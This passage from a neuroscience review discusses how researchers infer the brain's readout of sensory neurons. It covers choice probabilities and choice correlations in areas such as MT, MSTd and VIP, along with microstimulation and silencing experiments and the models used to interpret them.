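Ritchie and colleagues object that even a reliable link with behaviour doesn't show that information is in a format the brain can read. V1, for example, responds to simple features such as orientation, and neuroscientists don't think it represents object categories. Yet V1 activity can predict what people perceive or how well they perform. In one experiment they cite, by Haynes and Rees, it predicted whether people saw a visual illusion. Early processing affects later processing, which affects behaviour, so even "badly formatted" information in an early area can be linked with behaviour.

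In the earlier example with the light and the tone, suppose an animal has to report whether exactly one of them is on. Neuron 1 follows the light, neuron 2 follows the tone, and neuron 3 receives input from both and fires only when both are active. The animal's readout computes r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃. Suppose that neuron 1 sometimes stays silent when the light is on. If the tone is off, the readout is 0 and the animal wrongly reports "no". If the tone is on, neuron 3 stays silent too, so the readout is 1 and the animal wrongly reports "yes".

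If an experimenter records only neurons 1 and 2, a decoder that can compute exclusive-or will make the same mistakes as the animal, so the intersection information will be as high as it can be. But no weighted sum of neurons 1 and 2 gives the answer, and the brain has to add neuron 3 before its readout can use them. Information-theoretic measures can still be this high because they are defined for an ideal observer who can use the activity in any format.

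One reply is to compute intersection information from a linear decoder. In this example, a linear decoder of neurons 1 and 2 would fail, correctly showing that their format doesn't suit the readout. Weighted sums can still recover too much from large populations, but the decoder now also has to make the same mistakes as the animal.

Ritchie and colleagues propose predicting behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns, using a model that psychologists already have reason to believe. One example is the link between distance from a boundary and reaction time. Another is a study by Sha and colleagues, who asked people to rate how similar various animals and objects were, and compared the ratings with the similarity of the fMRI patterns. Where the two matched, a single scale from animate to inanimate explained the patterns best. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the format can hardly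 be wrong if the format itself predicts the behaviour, but they don't think these results settle what the brain represents.

This argument works best when different formats predict different behaviour. A blurred photograph might produce patterns close to the decoder's boundary in both an early and a late area, and also a slow answer, so reaction times would fit both areas. The tests that Majaj and colleagues used avoid this problem to some extent, because V4 and IT activity predicted different patterns of difficulty across tasks. A good choice of tasks can therefore rule out a format, but it can't distinguish IT from another area that merely receives an exact copy of IT's activity.

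## What do correlations between single neurons and choices reveal?

When a stimulus is hard to judge, an animal's answer varies from trial to trial, and so do its neurons' responses. If the brain relies on a particular neuron to make the judgment, that neuron's response should vary with the answer. Neuroscientists could measure this correlation with a single electrode long before they could record hundreds of cells at once, and it seemed to offer a direct way to find the neurons the brain uses for the judgment.

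### Moving dots

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, recorded 299 direction-selective neurons in four monkeys' middle temporal area (MT), a motion area also called V5. The monkeys watched a patch of dots for two seconds, then looked at one of two targets to report which way the dots were moving. The dots that moved together went either in the neuron's preferred direction or in the opposite one, while the rest jumped about at random. When few or none of the dots moved together, a monkey's answer to the same stimulus varied from trial to trial.

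For each neuron, the researchers calculated a choice probability. This is the chance that the neuron fired more on a trial when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a trial with the same stimulus when the monkey chose the opposite direction. It is 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the choice and 1 for a neuron that predicts it perfectly. For example, if a neuron fired 12, 15 and 18 spikes on three trials with the preferred choice, and 10, 13 and 16 on three trials with the opposite choice, the preferred-choice count is higher in six of the nine possible pairs. The choice probability is therefore 0.67.

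The MT neurons averaged about 0.55, which corresponds to firing about 7 per cent more on trials with the preferred choice. Only about a quarter of the neurons differed reliably from 0.5, but 84 per cent of those were above it. The effect was about the same when the researchers showed identical dots on every trial, so chance differences between dot patterns did not explain it. The effect disappeared, and perhaps slightly reversed, when they moved the dots out of the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to.

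A choice probability of 0.55 is surprisingly large, given how many MT cells a patch of moving dots excites. If the monkey added up the responses of thousands of these cells, and each had independent noise, a few extra spikes from one cell would hardly affect the total. To work out how close to 0.5 the choice probability should then be, we need a formula that relates a neuron's activity to the choice.

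### A neuron that the brain ignores

Choice correlation is a related measure that is easier to handle mathematically. It is the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's internal estimate of the stimulus, when the stimulus itself is fixed. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* derives it for a linear readout, ŝ = **w**ᵀ**r**. The estimate is a weighted sum of all the responses, so its covariance with neuron k is a weighted sum of the neuron's covariances with every cell, including itself:

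Cov(r_k, ŝ) = w₁Σ_k1 + … + w_NΣ_kN = (Σ**w**)_k

Dividing by the standard deviations of the neuron and the estimate gives the choice correlation:

C_k = (Σ**w**)_k / √(Σ_kk · **w**ᵀΣ**w**)

The neuron's own weight, w_k, appears in only one term of the sum. The other terms come from neurons that share noise with it, so its choice correlation can differ greatly from its influence on the choice.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1, their noise has a correlation of 0.3, and the readout uses only the first, so **w** = (1, 0). Then Σ**w** = (1, 0.3) and **w**ᵀΣ**w** = 1, which gives choice correlations of 1 and 0.3. The second neuron does not influence the animal's answer, but it still predicts the answer because it tends to fire more when the first neuron does.

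A neuron can also contribute to a decision without having any choice correlation. In the toy example with two tilted lines, the neurons had variances of 10 and 9 and a covariance of 9, and the decoder used the weights (1, −1). If the brain used the same weights, Σ**w** would be (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0). The choice correlations would be 0.32 for neuron 1 and exactly 0 for neuron 2, although their weights have the same magnitude. An experimenter who looked only for choice correlations would conclude that neuron 2 played no part in the decision.

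### From choice correlation to choice probability

Experimenters see only the animal's choice, not its internal estimate. Suppose the animal chooses by comparing the estimate with a threshold, and gives each answer half the time. If responses follow a normal distribution, the choice probability is ½ + (2/π) arcsin(C/√2). For weak correlations this is close to

CP ≈ ½ + (√2/π) C ≈ 0.5 + 0.45C

The ignored neuron in the example therefore has a choice probability of about 0.64, well above the average in MT. For the neuron that the brain uses, the approximation gives 0.95, but the true value is 1 because its response determines the choice completely.

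Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities in the presence of choice bias*, extended the approximation to animals that prefer one answer. If p is the share of trials on which the animal gives the more common answer, the term (√2/π) C is multiplied by

exp(−½[Φ⁻¹(p)]²) / (4p(1 − p))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the distribution below it. The factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and only 1.22 when p is 0.9, so a choice probability of 0.55 would rise to 0.56. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, looked for this small effect in Britten's recordings, and found preliminary evidence of it after averaging over many cells. Individual cells also had patterns of their own, which the researchers could largely explain by fluctuations that scale the responses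 of many neurons up or down together. A single choice probability per neuron, the usual way of reporting the data, hides these differences.

A choice probability of 0.55 is surprisingly large. By the formula, it corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11. If the readout adds up N neurons with equal variances and independent noise, each neuron's choice correlation is 1/√N, so 0.11 implies that the monkey used only about 80 cells. With 10,000 cells, the choice probability would be 0.5045, too close to 0.5 for most experiments to detect the difference. Britten and colleagues thought it likely that the monkeys combined signals from many neurons, and a choice probability of 0.55 fits that view only if the neurons share noise.

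Neurons need to share very little of their variability to correlate with choices. Suppose the readout subtracts the average response of a large pool of "left" neurons from that of a large pool of "right" neurons. Haefner's analysis shows that the choice probability depends only on how much more strongly neurons correlate within a pool than between pools. If that difference is δ, the choice correlation is √(δ/2), and a choice probability of 0.55 requires a δ of only about 0.025.

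### Working backwards to the weights

Anyone who knows the choice correlations and the noise covariance can work backwards to the readout. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, showed how the weights follow from quantities that experimenters can measure. Rearranging the formula for C_k gives

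**w** ∝ Σ⁻¹**SC**

where **S** is a matrix with the neurons' standard deviations on its diagonal. In the example with the ignored neuron, multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (1, 0.3) gives back (1, 0), so the calculation correctly reveals that the readout does not use the second neuron.

This works only if the covariance estimate is accurate. If the experimenter estimates the noise correlation as 0.2 when it is really 0.3, the calculation gives neuron 2 about a tenth of neuron 1's weight. If the estimate is 0.4, neuron 2 gets a negative weight of similar size. If the experimenter records only neuron 2, that neuron gets all the weight, because the calculation includes no other neuron that could explain the choice.

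These errors are much harder to avoid in a real population. A thousand neurons have 500,500 variances and covariances, and estimating an invertible covariance matrix takes more than a thousand trials. The neurons that matter may also lie in several brain areas, some of which are hard to record from simultaneously. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* offers a partial solution. Because neurons have measurable choice correlations, the readout must draw on the largest patterns of shared noise. Otherwise, very little of any neuron's variation would reach the choice. So an experimenter might learn something about the readout from a few large patterns, without knowing the rest of the matrix.

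### A test that needs no covariances

The covariance drops out entirely if the readout is optimal. The best linear weights are **w** = Σ⁻¹**f**′/I, where I is the linear Fisher information, **f**′ᵀΣ⁻¹**f**′. Substituting them gives Σ**w** = **f**′/I and **w**ᵀΣ**w** = 1/I, so

C_k = (f′_k/I) / (σ_k/√I) = (1/√I) / (σ_k/f′_k) = ϑ/ϑ_k

Here σ_k is the neuron's standard deviation, ϑ is the animal's discrimination threshold (1/√I if the readout is optimal), and ϑ_k is the threshold of an observer who sees only neuron k. If a monkey can distinguish directions 2 degrees apart, and an observer who sees only one of its neurons would need 20 degrees, that neuron's choice correlation should be 0.1 and its choice probability about 0.545. Researchers can measure all of these quantities by recording one neuron at a time.

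In the example with the ignored neuron, suppose both neurons respond equally strongly to the stimulus, so that each has a threshold of 1. An animal that uses only neuron 1 also has a threshold of 1. The test predicts a choice correlation of 1 for both neurons, but the measured values are 1 and 0.3, so the test correctly shows that the animal is wasting information. If neuron 2 instead responds only 0.3 times as strongly as neuron 1, its threshold is 3.3 and its predicted choice correlation is 0.3, which matches the measured value. The test is right again, because the best readout now ignores neuron 2.

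Britten's recordings had already shown a pattern of this kind in two of the four monkeys, where neurons with lower thresholds had higher choice probabilities (a correlation of −0.56). In the other two monkeys the correlation was only −0.07. Haefner and colleagues developed a test of optimal weights in 2013, and Pitkow and colleagues applied the same reasoning in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (2015) to monkeys judging their heading, or direction of movement.

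Researchers have found choice correlations consistent with near-optimal readout in the vestibular nuclei (the brainstem's first relay for inner-ear signals), the cerebellar nuclei, and MSTd, a cortical area that combines visual and physical motion. According to *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion*, an earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues had found higher choice probabilities in the brainstem and cerebellum than in MSTd. In the brainstem and cerebellum, almost all the neurons with significant choice probabilities responded selectively to being moved through space. The inner ear's sensors for straight-line acceleration respond the same way to a tilt of the head, and neurons that reproduced this ambiguous signal had choice probabilities close to chance.

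The ventral intraparietal area (VIP) did not fit the pattern. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* compares it with MSTd. Monkeys sat on a moving platform or watched moving dots that simulated the motion, and reported whether they were heading to the left or right of straight ahead. For each area, the researchers fitted a line relating the measured choice correlations to the predicted ones, ϑ/ϑ_k. If readout were optimal, the slope would be 1.

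| Area | Slope, physical motion (95% interval) | Slope, visual motion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MSTd, 129 neurons | 1.11 (0.83 to 1.54) | 1.24 (0.94 to 1.78) |
| VIP, 88 neurons | 2.37 (1.97 to 3.08) | 1.98 (1.41 to 2.74) |

The slopes for MSTd are compatible with optimal readout, but the intervals are wide enough to include sizeable departures from it. VIP neurons correlated with the monkeys' choices about twice as strongly as they would under optimal readout. Silencing VIP did not impair the monkeys' judgements, however, so the stronger correlation is not good evidence that the brain relies on VIP more than it should.

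### Passing the test without being used

Even a slope of exactly 1 does not show that the readout uses a particular neuron. Suppose the population has information-limiting correlations, so that its covariance is Σ₀ + ε**f**′**f**′ᵀ. For any unbiased set of weights,

(Σ**w**)_k = (Σ₀**w**)_k + εf′_k

If the readout spreads its weights over a large population, it averages away nearly all of the noise in Σ₀, so its threshold, ϑ, is about √ε. The formula then reduces to C_k ≈ √ε · f′_k/σ_k, which is again ϑ/ϑ_k. The neuron's own weight no longer appears in it, so even a neuron with a weight of zero passes the test.

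Many different readouts of such a population perform almost equally well, so the brain would not need to find one precise set of weights. For the same reason, choice correlations can show that the animal loses little of the available information without showing which neurons that information comes from.

Pitkow and colleagues infer something different from the size of choice correlations. If information kept growing with the number of neurons and the brain used all of it, the animal's threshold would be far below any single neuron's, and choice correlations would be too small to measure. Since choice correlations are measurable, they propose that the information reaching the decision is severely limited. Either the population has information-limiting correlations and the readout is near-optimal, or the readout ignores correlations and so fails to cancel noise that it could have cancelled.

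### When the average response carries no signal

A linear analysis misses neurons that the brain combines nonlinearly. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cell that responds strongly to an edge of one tilt, and whose response changes sign if black and white swap places. The cell's average response to the two versions is the same for every tilt. But the size of its response depends on the tilt, so a later neuron could get information about the tilt by squaring the cell's output.

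Exclusive-or is a more extreme case. If two neurons each respond with +1 or −1 and the animal reports whether the responses differ, each neuron has a choice correlation of zero even though the animal needs both, but the product of their responses predicts the choice perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore compute choice correlations for products, squares and similar combinations of responses. If the readout is optimal, each combination should have a choice correlation equal to its sensitivity divided by the animal's.

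They tested this on recordings from V1 in monkeys that had to judge which of two distributions a tilted stimulus came from. The data were consistent with near-optimal nonlinear readout. Allowing for nonlinear readout widens the range of codes that the test can detect, but the theory still assumes that signals flow only from the sensory neurons to the choice.

### Signals from the decision

A correlation has the same size whether the neuron influences the choice or the choice influences the neuron. Chicharro and colleagues note that their formula linking choice correlation to choice probability holds in both cases. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* adds a third possibility, in which only one neuron receives a signal, from lower or higher brain areas, and its neighbours reflect the signal because they are connected to that neuron.

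Britten and colleagues tried to use timing to determine whether MT activity drives the decision or reflects it. They reasoned that a signal sent back from the decision should build up gradually as the monkey makes up its mind. But the difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed constant, so they concluded that MT activity was driving the decision.

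In 2009, Nienborg and Cumming found reason to doubt this interpretation in area V2, where choice probability also rose quickly and then stayed level. They measured how much random fluctuations in the stimulus affected the monkeys' choices at each moment. This influence peaked early and then declined, as it would if the monkeys tended to decide early and pay less attention to what followed. If noise in V2 affected the choice in the same way as the stimulus did, late noise should also have mattered less, and choice probability should have fallen. Feedback from a decision already under way would keep it high.

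Feedback could also produce the pattern that seems to indicate optimal readout. In the model in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, the brain sends its current belief about the answer back to sensory neurons. As the belief that the answer is "right" grows, the neurons' responses change along **f**′, as they would for a rightward stimulus. A neuron's covariance with the choice is then proportional to f′_k, and its choice correlation to f′_k/σ_k, just as under optimal readout. In this model the shared noise depends on the task, because **f**′ depends on which stimuli the animal is comparing. An experimenter therefore could not assume that the covariance measured in one task holds in another.

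The two accounts differ in that optimal readout predicts a slope of 1, while feedback can produce any positive slope. The MSTd results are therefore somewhat better evidence for readout than a simple correlation between sensitivity and choice would be. Slopes of about 2, as in VIP, might be expected if VIP receives a strong signal about the choice.

*Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) directly supports this reading of VIP. Neurons in VIP and MSTd seemed to have similar tuning curves during the heading task. But when the researchers separated the effects of stimulus and choice, they found that tuning in MSTd was mainly sensory, while choice signals dominated in VIP.

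A neuron that signals only the monkey's choice can easily be mistaken for one that signals the heading. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes when the monkey chooses "right" and 10 when it chooses "left", whatever the heading. If the monkey answers correctly on 90 per cent of trials, the neuron averages 19 spikes for rightward headings and 11 for leftward ones, so it looks like a sensory neuron that prefers rightward motion. A decoder could estimate the heading from the neuron's activity, and the neuron's choice probability would be 1. To expose the mistake, an experimenter has to compare trials with different headings but the same choice.

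Zaidel and colleagues also found that the stimulus tuning of VIP neurons did not predict their choice signals. This may seem to contradict the close relationship between measured and predicted choice correlations in VIP (a correlation of 0.80 for physical motion and 0.75 for visual motion). The two results may be compatible because a neuron's threshold, measured during the task, may include its choice signal, so a cell that mostly follows the choice would appear sensitive to the heading and also have a high choice correlation.

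Evidence from other areas also makes a purely feedforward account hard to maintain. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* reports that the pattern of MT activity associated with the choice differs from the one associated with the stimulus. Under optimal readout, only noise that looks like a change in the stimulus should affect the choice, so the mismatch could come from feedback or from a suboptimal readout. In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained two monkeys to give more weight to different parts of the motion stimulus. Some components of the MT responses did not make sense as consequences of the brain reading motion from MT. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* cites work that attributes nearly all of choice probability to feedback, at least in a task like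 its own.

### The eye movement that gives the answer

A third variable can also link a neuron to a choice. Monkeys usually answer by moving their eyes, and some visual neurons fire more before an eye movement towards their receptive field. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, tested whether this contributes to choice probability in MT. They divided recording sites into congruent sites, where the answer that matched the preferred direction required an eye movement towards the receptive field, and incongruent sites, where it required one away from it.

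For moving dots, the average choice probability was 0.527 at congruent sites and 0.488 at incongruent ones. The two groups carried similar amounts of information about the stimulus, so optimal readout does not explain the difference. The average over all 129 sites was 0.51, which would have hidden the difference.

Training produced the effect. The monkeys first learned the task with drifting gratings, and at that stage the averages were 0.513 and 0.512. After weeks of practice with the dots, the averages for the same kind of grating were 0.55 and 0.487, although the neurons' sensitivity to the gratings had not changed detectably. The difference appeared about 68 milliseconds after the stimulus, at roughly the same time as the sensory response and long before the monkey could move its eyes.

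Laamerad and colleagues do not conclude that the signal was only a by-product. After the training with dots, silencing MT biased the monkeys' eye movements away from the silenced receptive fields, so the activity influenced the answer. But the influence was partly on where the monkey looked, which is different from supplying evidence about motion. An experiment in another part of cortex suggests that the planned response can also affect the sensory judgement. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* reports that an upcoming eye movement altered how neurons in the lateral intraparietal area responded to visual motion, even when the movement was not towards their receptive fields.

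### What survives of the feedforward account

Feedback and eye movements don't rule out a contribution from readout. One test of that contribution uses MSTd cells that prefer opposite headings for physical and visual motion. Suppose such a cell prefers rightward physical motion and leftward visual motion, and the readout always treats its spikes as evidence for "right". In visual motion trials, the monkey should then choose "right" more often when the cell fires more. This is opposite to the cell's visual preference, so its choice probability should be below 0.5. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* used the unusual choice probabilities of these cells to separate the effects of readout from those of shared noise.

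*Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion* states that the brain reads MSTd neurons according to their preference for physical motion, and that this selective readout matters at least as much as correlated noise. Shared noise alone therefore can't account for the choice probabilities. The result is weaker evidence against feedback, since feedback from the decision would have a similar effect if it followed the cells' preference for physical motion.

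Very early activity is harder to attribute to feedback from a decision about the current stimulus. *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity* (2026) used EEG to measure choice probability in people judging the contrast of a stimulus. It found that the C1, the first response of visual cortex to signals arriving from the eye, was linked to their choices. A machine-learning decoder applied to the same data missed the effect, presumably because the link held only for some reaction times and the decoder was given no information about how the C1 appears across the scalp.

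The choice signals in one small piece of cortex can have several sources at once. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded from MT in two monkeys and V4 in two others while the monkeys judged motion or shapes. They analysed the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many cells near the electrode, including the input they receive. The field potential persists when a drug stops the local cells from firing. If a choice signal in the field potential also persists, the local cells' spikes can't be producing that signal.

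Before the injection, fast fluctuations of 70 to 150 cycles per second had an average choice probability of 0.521, which fell to 0.501 afterward. For slower fluctuations of 30 to 70 cycles per second, the average was 0.526 before and 0.521 after. The researchers matched the task's difficulty so that the monkeys performed equally well before and after. They interpret the faster signal as part of what the area contributes to the decision and the slower one as arriving from elsewhere. The slower signal could be feedback, but it could also be noise shared with another sensory area whose output informs the choice.

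Timing did not distinguish the two. Before the injection, the choice signals appeared after about 101 milliseconds in the faster band and 110 in the slower one, which was not a reliable difference. This weakens both Britten's 1996 argument from the early onset of choice probability and the opposite argument that a late signal must be feedback.

Fluctuations slower than 30 cycles per second differed between the monkeys. In three of them, choice probability before the stimulus appeared was higher after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* found no appreciable contribution from the animals' previous choices in its own task, so past trials may matter for some signals and tasks but not others.

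Hou and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to identify the stimulus from the faster fluctuations. In V4 its accuracy was 62.6 per cent before the injection and 61.6 per cent after. In MT it fell from 56.6 to 51.9 per cent. That change was not statistically significant, but with only 14 sessions in all and accuracy so close to chance, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. In V4, at least, an experimenter could still decode the stimulus about as well as before, even though the local neurons had stopped firing and could no longer send that information to the rest of the brain.

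## Does changing the activity show whether the brain uses it?

Experimenters can also change neural activity and see whether the animal's behaviour changes. For a linear readout, ŝ = **w**ᵀ**r**, adding activity **Δ** to the neurons shifts the animal's estimate by **w**ᵀ**Δ**. This shift does not depend on the noise covariance, which can give a neuron a choice correlation even if the brain does not use that neuron. In the earlier example with weights of (1, 0), the second neuron had a choice correlation of 0.3, but adding spikes to it would not change the animal's answers.

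The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain keeps working as before and that the experimenter knows what **Δ** is. Either assumption may be false, and most disputes about these experiments concern one of them.

### Extra spikes in area MT

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated small groups of cells in the motion area MT while monkeys judged which way a patch of dots was moving. MT suits this experiment because neighbouring cells prefer similar directions, so a weak current excites cells with similar preferences. On a random half of the trials, the electrode delivered 200 pulses of 10 microamps every second for as long as the dots were visible (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990, *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*). Earlier measurements suggested that such pulses directly excite cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip.

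The current made the monkeys choose the cells' preferred direction more often. At one site, it had the same effect on the monkey's choices as making an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots move in that direction, and at another, 20.1 per cent. For comparison, in one recording session a monkey needed 6.1 per cent of the dots to move together to answer correctly 82 per cent of the time. The team tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30, with the bias towards the preferred direction at 29 of those.

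For an unbiased readout, whose weights satisfy **w**ᵀ**f**′ = 1, this equivalent change in the stimulus is **w**ᵀ**Δ**. Nobody counted the spikes that the current added, so the experiment measures the weights multiplied by an unknown amount of activity.

The monkeys answered with an eye movement, so the current might have biased their eye movements without changing the motion they perceived. Newsome and colleagues think this very unlikely, partly because the eye movement that stood for the preferred direction differed from site to site. In one electrode track, two sites 250 micrometres apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's answers in opposite directions. The effect also shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells covered.

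So the brain's readout treats activity in one of these groups as evidence for the direction that the group prefers. This conclusion is about many cells together and depends on their being similar. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, Cicmil and Krug (2015) report that raising the current to 80 microamps abolished the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task. A strong current probably also reaches cells that prefer other directions. Their weights have the opposite sign, so the contributions to **w**ᵀ**Δ** cancel.

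Stimulating cells that are tuned to a variable doesn't always affect judgements of it. Many MT cells are also tuned to depth, as signalled by small differences between the images in the two eyes. Uka and DeAngelis stimulated such cells during two depth tasks, and the current biased the monkeys' answers when the differences in depth were large but not when they were fine. Yet some of the cells were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the fine task. A decoder could have read fine depth from these cells, but the monkeys seem to have relied on others, possibly in V4, where stimulation does bias fine judgements.

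An effect of stimulation can also come from training. Cicmil and Krug report that monkeys can learn to detect weak currents in every visual area tested, from about 6 microamps in V1 to 11 in inferotemporal cortex. Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect stimulation of a small patch of V1, and the monkeys became worse at seeing real objects at the matching place in the visual field. Retraining them on real objects reversed the change. A behavioural effect after such training shows what the brain can learn to use, which may differ from what it used before. Salzman's monkeys had less reason to learn to use the current, because they earned rewards only for reporting the real motion of the dots and lost rewards by following the current.

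### Silencing MT and LIP

Silencing an area tests whether behavior changes without its normal activity. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared the effects of silencing MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps plan eye movements. While a monkey watches moving dots, the firing of many LIP cells ramps up or down, faster when the motion is stronger, as if the cells were adding up the evidence. Many researchers therefore thought LIP might compute the decision.

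The team recorded from MT and LIP, then injected muscimol, a drug that stops cell bodies from firing but spares the axons that pass through. They injected it where they had found the most cells with responses typical of the area, and used an electrode array about a millimetre away to confirm that the cells stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
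| Fall in the monkeys' sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys could make the decision without LIP, even though it was the area with the stronger link to their choices. Silencing it did not shift their choices towards either side or change how much weight they gave to early or late motion. But in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, the drug made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9 per cent less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals are probably not critical for the decision, and may come from feedback or from long training.

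Earlier stimulation results had suggested that the brain does use LIP activity to make these choices. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated groups of LIP cells during a similar task, and the monkeys chose the target in those cells' part of the visual field more often. They also made those choices faster and the opposite choices more slowly. Katz and colleagues reply that a current can excite areas connected to LIP, so the effect need not arise in LIP itself. That is a fair objection, but silencing also has problems, described below.

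### Two areas for judging heading

VIP and MSTd show a similar dissociation, and researchers have worked out what it implies about the readout weights. In the heading task, when the monkey physically moved, the slope of the measured choice correlations against those predicted by optimal readout was 1.11 in MSTd and 2.37 in VIP. Individual neurons had about the same thresholds in the two areas. From the choice correlations, one would expect VIP to matter more.

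In *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons*, Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki found that silencing MSTd made monkeys' heading thresholds worse. When Chen and colleagues silenced VIP, thresholds did not change significantly for physical or visual motion. The VIP recordings and silencing came from different monkeys, whose brains might have differed. To check, the researchers found cells with high choice correlations in another monkey and then silenced those sites, with a similar result.

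Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*. They treat each area as supplying one noisy estimate of the heading, and the brain as taking a weighted sum:

ŝ = a_M ŝ_M + a_V ŝ_V, with a_M + a_V = 1

Here M stands for MSTd and V for VIP, and the weights add up to 1 because the monkeys' judgements are unbiased. The two estimates have variances ε_MM and ε_VV and covariance ε_MV. If the experimenter silences VIP, only the MSTd estimate is left, and the square of the monkey's threshold becomes ε_MM. Silencing MSTd gives ε_VV in the same way. Both variances are hard to get from recordings because they depend on the noise of whole populations.

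The slope of the choice correlations in an area, β, depends on how its estimate varies with the total:

β_M = (a_M ε_MM + a_V ε_MV) / ϑ²

where ϑ is the threshold of the intact animal. The formula for VIP is the same with the letters swapped. If the two areas share no noise, ε_MV is zero, and dividing one slope by the other gives

a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) × (ε_VV / ε_MM)

The first factor comes from choice correlations and the second from silencing, so calculating the weights takes both experiments. If the areas share noise, the calculation also requires ε_MV. Nobody had measured it, so the researchers considered two very different possibilities.

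**Too much weight on VIP.** In the first model, the information in each area keeps growing with the number of neurons. Given the size of the choice correlations, the brain must then be reading only the noisiest pattern of activity in each area. From recordings of pairs of neurons, the researchers estimated variances of 15 for MSTd and 45 for VIP (in squared degrees). Assuming no shared noise, the best readout would give MSTd about three times the weight of VIP. Its variance would be 0.75² × 15 + 0.25² × 45, or about 11, for a threshold of 3.4 degrees.

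The inferred weights were closer to an even split, with a ratio of 0.8. An exactly even split gives a variance of 0.5² × 15 + 0.5² × 45 = 15. Silencing VIP also gives 15, the variance of MSTd alone. The monkey loses VIP's information but also its noise, which it had been weighting too heavily, and the two effects cancel. Silencing MSTd leaves VIP's variance of 45 and a much worse threshold.

**Too little weight on VIP.** In the second model, information-limiting correlations keep the threshold above a minimum, and the areas share some of this noise. The fitted variances are 5 for MSTd and 38 for VIP, with a covariance of 10, and MSTd has about 14 times the weight of VIP. To see why this fits the data, suppose that the brain ignores VIP altogether. The threshold is then √5, or 2.2 degrees, and silencing VIP changes nothing. The slope is 1 for MSTd and ε_MV/ε_MM = 10/5 = 2 for VIP. The VIP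 slope is fairly close to the measured 2.37, even though VIP has no influence on the choice.

The best possible readout in this second case has a threshold of 1.98 degrees. By the same formulas, it would subtract a little of the VIP estimate to cancel noise that VIP and MSTd share, much as the decoder in the toy example subtracted neuron 2. The brain therefore loses only about 20 per cent of the available information by neglecting VIP.

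The two models agree about the existing data but make different predictions:

| | Too much weight on VIP | Too little weight on VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Best ratio of weights, MSTd to VIP | 2.8 | 9 |
| Inferred ratio | 0.8 | 14 |
| Share of the information that the brain uses | Under 1% with 1,000 neurons | About 80% |
| Silencing VIP gradually | Judgements improve, then worsen | Hardly any change |
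| Choice correlations in MSTd while VIP is silent | About double | About the same |

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues think the second model is much more likely. If the brain wasted nearly all its information, monkeys should be able to keep improving with practice for a very long time, but their thresholds usually stop falling within a few weeks. The first model also works only if the noise in the two areas is almost unrelated, since even weak shared noise would make silencing VIP improve the monkeys' judgements. The argument from waste is weaker, because the mice described earlier seem to use very little of the orientation information in their visual cortex, at least in the tasks researchers have given them.

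Stimulation can also help to choose between the models. The first model gives VIP a large weight, so adding spikes there should bias the monkey's judgements. *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, a review, reports that stimulating MSTd biased judgements of heading from visual motion, while stimulating VIP did not. This favours the second model, unless the current excited VIP cells with opposite preferences and their effects cancelled. The question is still open, because *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* cites an earlier study that did find evidence for a causal role of VIP.

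The role of MSTd is also not clear enough for the model. Both models predict a larger loss from silencing it than the experiments found, so the drug may have missed part of the area, or a third area may contribute. According to *Temporal and spatial properties of vestibular signals for perception of self-motion*, stimulating or silencing MSTd has large effects on visual judgements of heading but no significant effect on judgements made while the monkey physically moves. Silencing the parieto-insular vestibular cortex does impair the latter. If that is right, the calculation above for physical motion leaves out an area that matters more than either of the two it includes. The same reasoning is safer for the visual task, where the slopes were 1.24 and 1.98.

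### When silencing an area changes nothing

A null result is hard to interpret even without a second area, because a population can contain many copies of the same information. In the earlier table of information-limiting noise, 100,000 neurons had a threshold of about 0.2 degrees. Silencing half of them raises the threshold by about 1 per cent if the readout rescales the remaining activity. No ordinary experiment would detect that change, even if every silenced cell had been contributing.

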